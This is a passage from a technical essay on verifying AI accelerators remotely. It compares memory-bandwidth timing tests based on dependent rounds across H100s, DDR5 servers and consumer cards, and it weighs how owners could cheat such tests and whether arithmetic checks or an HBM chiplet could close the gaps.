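Four cards can share the reading only if each can work on its own part. The work of evaluating a polynomial can be split almost perfectly, because the cards only need to exchange one number each at the end.

Ethash is hard to divide among several cards because the links between them are much slower than their memory. Suppose four cards each hold a quarter of a 64 GiB dataset. Three times out of four, the next row that a hash needs is on another card, so the card must send the 128-byte mix there (or fetch the row, which is just as large). With a PCIe 5 link of 64 GB/s per card, the four can send 256 GB/s in total. They can read at most 256 ÷ 0.75 = 341 GB/s, a tenth of what an H100 reads, even though their own memory delivers 4 TB/s. This limit depends on the mix being as large as the row. If each step read 4 KiB and passed on only 32 bytes, the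 links would hardly slow the cards down.

However, Ethash measures a total, so several slower machines can together match a faster one. Ten such groups of cards would match one H100. About six DDR5 servers, each with its own copy of the dataset, would also match it if they could read scattered rows at full speed.

To stop machines from adding up their bandwidth, the verifier needs one long computation that they can't divide. Suppose the prover reads a batch of scattered pieces of data, mixes everything into a short digest, and computes all the addresses for the next batch from that digest. This is one dependent round. Cards that share the data have to exchange their parts of the digest in every round before any of them can continue. The time per round is roughly

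latency + batch size ÷ bandwidth + exchange

An H100 has a memory latency of 353 nanoseconds and does not need to exchange data with other devices. *Performance Characterizations and Usage Guidelines of Samsung CXL Memory Module Hybrid Prototype* (2025) reports a latency of 123 nanoseconds for DDR5, or 216 if the memory is attached to the server's other processor. Exchanging data between cards in one server takes perhaps 1 microsecond. Between machines on a fast network, it takes about 2 microseconds, the upper end of the range that Cankaya gives for a round trip.

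If the consumer cards have the same latency as the H100, reading 80 GB in dependent rounds takes:

| Batch size | Rounds | H100 | DDR5 server | Four cards, one server | Four cards, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 MB | 800,000 | 306 ms | 229 ms | 1,102 ms | 1,902 ms |
| 1 MB | 80,000 | 52 ms | 140 ms | 128 ms | 208 ms |
| 10 MB | 8,000 | 27 ms | 131 ms | 31 ms | 39 ms |
| 100 MB | 800 | 24 ms | 130 ms | 21 ms | 22 ms |

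With small batches, latency takes up most of the time, and the DDR5 server is fastest. With large batches, the cards exchange digests so rarely that the delay no longer matters. The H100 is faster than both only for batches between about 0.17 and 21 MB. The best compromise is about 0.9 MB, where both substitutes take 2.5 times as long as the H100.

*Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) reports that on the Xeon Max, too, DDR latency rises above HBM latency under heavy load.

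Dependent rounds are less effective against other substitutes. With 1 MB batches, a server with two processors takes 82 milliseconds, only 1.6 times as long as the H100. An A100 takes about 69 milliseconds, which is 1.33 times as long as the H100, compared with 1.67 times in a plain scan. The gap is smaller because the rounds depend more on latency, which has barely changed between the two generations. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) implies that a read from main memory takes about 550 clock cycles on an A100 and 650 on an H800, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA designed for China.

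The verifier must also send only one challenge at a time. If it sent several independent ones, the cards could work on one while waiting for messages about another.

### A combined test

The constructions so far contain most of the parts of a better test. A verifier could combine them as follows:

1. *Fill.* It sends a fresh seed, and the accelerator generates 72 GB of labels from it in many small graphs, as in Amodo's erasure test.
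2. *Wait.* At a random time, the verifier sends a nonce.
3. *Read.* Starting from the nonce, the accelerator carries out 1.44 million dependent rounds of 1 MB each.
4. *Answer.* It returns the last digest, and the verifier checks that it is correct and arrived on time.

The first 72,000 rounds read as many bytes as the memory holds, but they choose addresses at random and so touch only 63 percent of the data. The full run reads 20 times as much and misses almost nothing. By the formula above, it takes:

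| Machine | Time |
|---|---|
| H100 | 0.94 s |
| A100 | 1.25 s |
| DDR5 server, two processors | 1.48 s |
| Four 24 GB cards in one server | 2.3 s |
| DDR5 server, one processor | 2.5 s |
| Four 24 GB cards on a network | 3.7 s |
| H100 reading host memory | over 22 s |

A verifier 5,000 kilometers away would receive the H100's answer after about 0.97 seconds, so a deadline of 1.1 seconds would exclude all the other machines. The deadline would also prevent an owner from using the memory for something else and reloading the data when a challenge arrives, because moving 72 GB over PCIe takes 1.1 seconds before the run can properly begin.

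Dependent rounds also make it hard for a cheat to move even a little data out of HBM. A 1 MB batch has about 15,600 pieces of 64 bytes. If a cheat moves 1 percent of the data (0.7 GB) to host memory, nearly every round has to wait for about 156 pieces from host memory. If they take a total of 1.16 microseconds to arrive, the run takes at least 1.67 seconds. In the residency test, moving the same amount of data might add only 4 milliseconds.

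For the same reason, the labels don't need to be very slow to rebuild. Amodo used graphs of 32,768 labels on its GPUs, which take 486 hashes per stored label. With graphs of 128 labels, rebuilding one label takes at least 3.1 microseconds at the speed of Amodo's processor. A prover missing 1 percent of the labels would lose that much time in nearly every round and need more than five seconds. The smaller graphs take 118 hashes per stored label, so at the average speed Amodo extrapolated for a GB200 tray, they would fill 72 GB in about four minutes, compared with about 16 minutes for Amodo's graphs.

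The verifier could instead send 72 GB of random data, which takes 58 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that an erasure protocol of this kind has an unconditional security proof, while graph-based protocols rely on a random oracle. But for 10,000 accelerators the verifier would have to send 720 TB, which would take almost a week over the same connection.

The verifier can check the answers by repeating the run on a DDR5 server before it sends the challenge. At the speed of Amodo's AES function on 32 threads, the server fills its memory in 3.4 minutes and then needs 2.5 seconds per challenge. With a new seed every day and a test every hour, about three servers could check 1,000 accelerators. BLAKE3 suits GPUs better but is slower on ordinary processors, so checking would take the verifier longer.

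An hourly test would use less than 0.03 percent of the accelerator's time, but the data would permanently occupy nine tenths of its memory. The owner could instead fill the memory once a day just before a test and free it afterward. That takes about 0.3 percent of the day, but it gives the owner four minutes' notice, enough to switch to an accelerator that has just passed another test. The verifier would therefore have to simultaneously test all the accelerators the owner claims to have.

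### The untested step

The fill has a security proof in the random oracle model, but its speed on an H100 is an extrapolation. No proof or experiment supports the dependent rounds, and the fill can't replace them. *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance* (Ren and Devadas, 2017) gives a graph of stacked butterflies as an example of a function that needs a lot of memory but not much bandwidth, and Amodo's graphs also consist of butterflies.

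The estimate of 0.65 microseconds per round on an H100 is optimistic. It assumes that the chip can read scattered 64-byte pieces at its full bandwidth, but Manjunath and Ramachandra M came close to that bandwidth only when reading data in order. It also leaves out the time to gather the digest from across the chip. If the processing units exchange their results through the L2 cache, one write and one read add about 0.3 microseconds to each round. The run then takes 1.37 seconds, close to the 1.48 seconds of the two-processor server, which would also need some time to gather its digest.

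Hashing could make the test useless. In Condrey's experiment, an H100 spent about 79 microseconds per step on work other than reading, mostly on 20 or more hashes, or up to 4 microseconds per hash. Even if a hash took the H100 only 2 microseconds, a round with one hash would take 2.65 microseconds on the H100 but only 1.8 on a DDR5 server with a single processor. Larger batches would make the H100 faster than the server again, but the consumer cards would then be nearly as fast as the H100.

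Condrey's program used a single thread, and a program that spread the work over many threads might do much better. The verifier could also replace the hash with a lighter function, like the one multiplication and one exclusive-or that Ethash uses for every four bytes. But then the cheat might find a way to compute the digest without reading everything, and nobody has proved that such a function rules this out.

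A fairly simple first experiment would be to run the same loop on an H100, an A100, a two-processor server and four consumer cards, with batches from 0.1 to 100 MB, and look for a batch size at which the H100 clearly outperforms the others.

Genuine accelerators would also fail sometimes, because a single wrong bit in the 72 GB would change the digest. Patel and colleagues write that, in data from large cloud companies, HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures.

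### The processor beside the memory

A memory test provides little evidence of how fast a chip can do arithmetic. The combined test needs only enough processing power to mix the data as it arrives, so a much weaker chip with the same HBM could pass. An owner could even take the HBM from a discarded accelerator and attach it to a simple controller. The US threshold for data centers is based only on processing performance, which this test doesn't measure.

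The verifier could add a test of arithmetic, such as the matrix multiplications that Monfared and colleagues ran on an H100. Checking the product takes little computation, but rounding can make a correct answer look slightly wrong. Monfared and colleagues suggest either allowing a small error or using whole numbers modulo a prime, which give exact results.

A prover could pass both tests with two different machines, using a Corsair card to multiply the matrices and a weak chip with HBM to answer the memory challenges. To link the tests, the verifier could require the prover to take the matrices from the data in memory. But a matrix with 32,768 rows and columns of 16-bit numbers takes up 2.1 GB, and a PCIe 5 link carries two of them in 67 milliseconds. At 500 trillion operations per second, the multiplication takes about 140 milliseconds, so the Corsair card could receive its next matrices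 while still multiplying the current ones.

### The key in another machine

The answer to a memory challenge doesn't depend on the accelerator's secret key. A decoy without fast memory, which the test is meant to catch, could therefore pass if it had the extracted key. It would forward each challenge to the real accelerator abroad, then sign the answer and return it.

Only the extra network delay would reveal the decoy. A detour to a machine 5,000 kilometers away would add 33 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice in a run of nearly a second. A nearby verifier could shorten the run to 72,000 rounds, which take an H100 about 47 milliseconds, and the same detour would then lengthen it by 70 percent. But the owner could use a faster accelerator, such as a GB200, which has the same latency and a bandwidth of 8 TB/s. It would finish about 12 milliseconds earlier than the H100, enough to hide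 the delay from a distance of roughly 1,900 kilometers.

Requiring signatures during the run wouldn't help either. It would slow down an owner whose key was far from the memory, but someone who has extracted a key can keep a copy next to each machine.

### A chip beneath the memory

A timing test infers what is happening in the memory from outside. In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes observing it directly, with a small additional chip (a chiplet) beneath the HBM stacks. All data passing between the processor and the memory would go through or past this chiplet, so it could take snapshots of the memory, record the instructions sent to the GPU, or check that randomly chosen parts of a computation are correct.

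The chiplet wouldn't need to fill the memory with test data, and the owner could run any model that fits. The chiplet could also measure how much arithmetic the processor does. One design could work in accelerators from different companies because HBM follows a common standard. The chiplet would be hard to reach physically, and Petrie wants its design to be open source so that others can inspect it. The verifier would not have to trust the accelerator's main processor.

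But Petrie's chiplet would have to go into accelerators during manufacture, whereas a memory test could run on H100s that owners already have. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Onni Aarne write that HBM can currently do little or no programmable computing. That may change. Memory makers have proposed stacks with built-in processors, and Patel and colleagues expect the next generation, HBM4, to have custom chips at the base of the stack.

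The chiplet would also need a secret key to sign its reports, or any computer could imitate it. An owner who extracted that key could forge reports from an accelerator that was no longer there. Because the chiplet sits beneath the memory, extracting its key would be harder than reading one from the main processor, but Petrie's case then depends on the chiplet resisting physical attack, a dependence that memory tests are meant to avoid.
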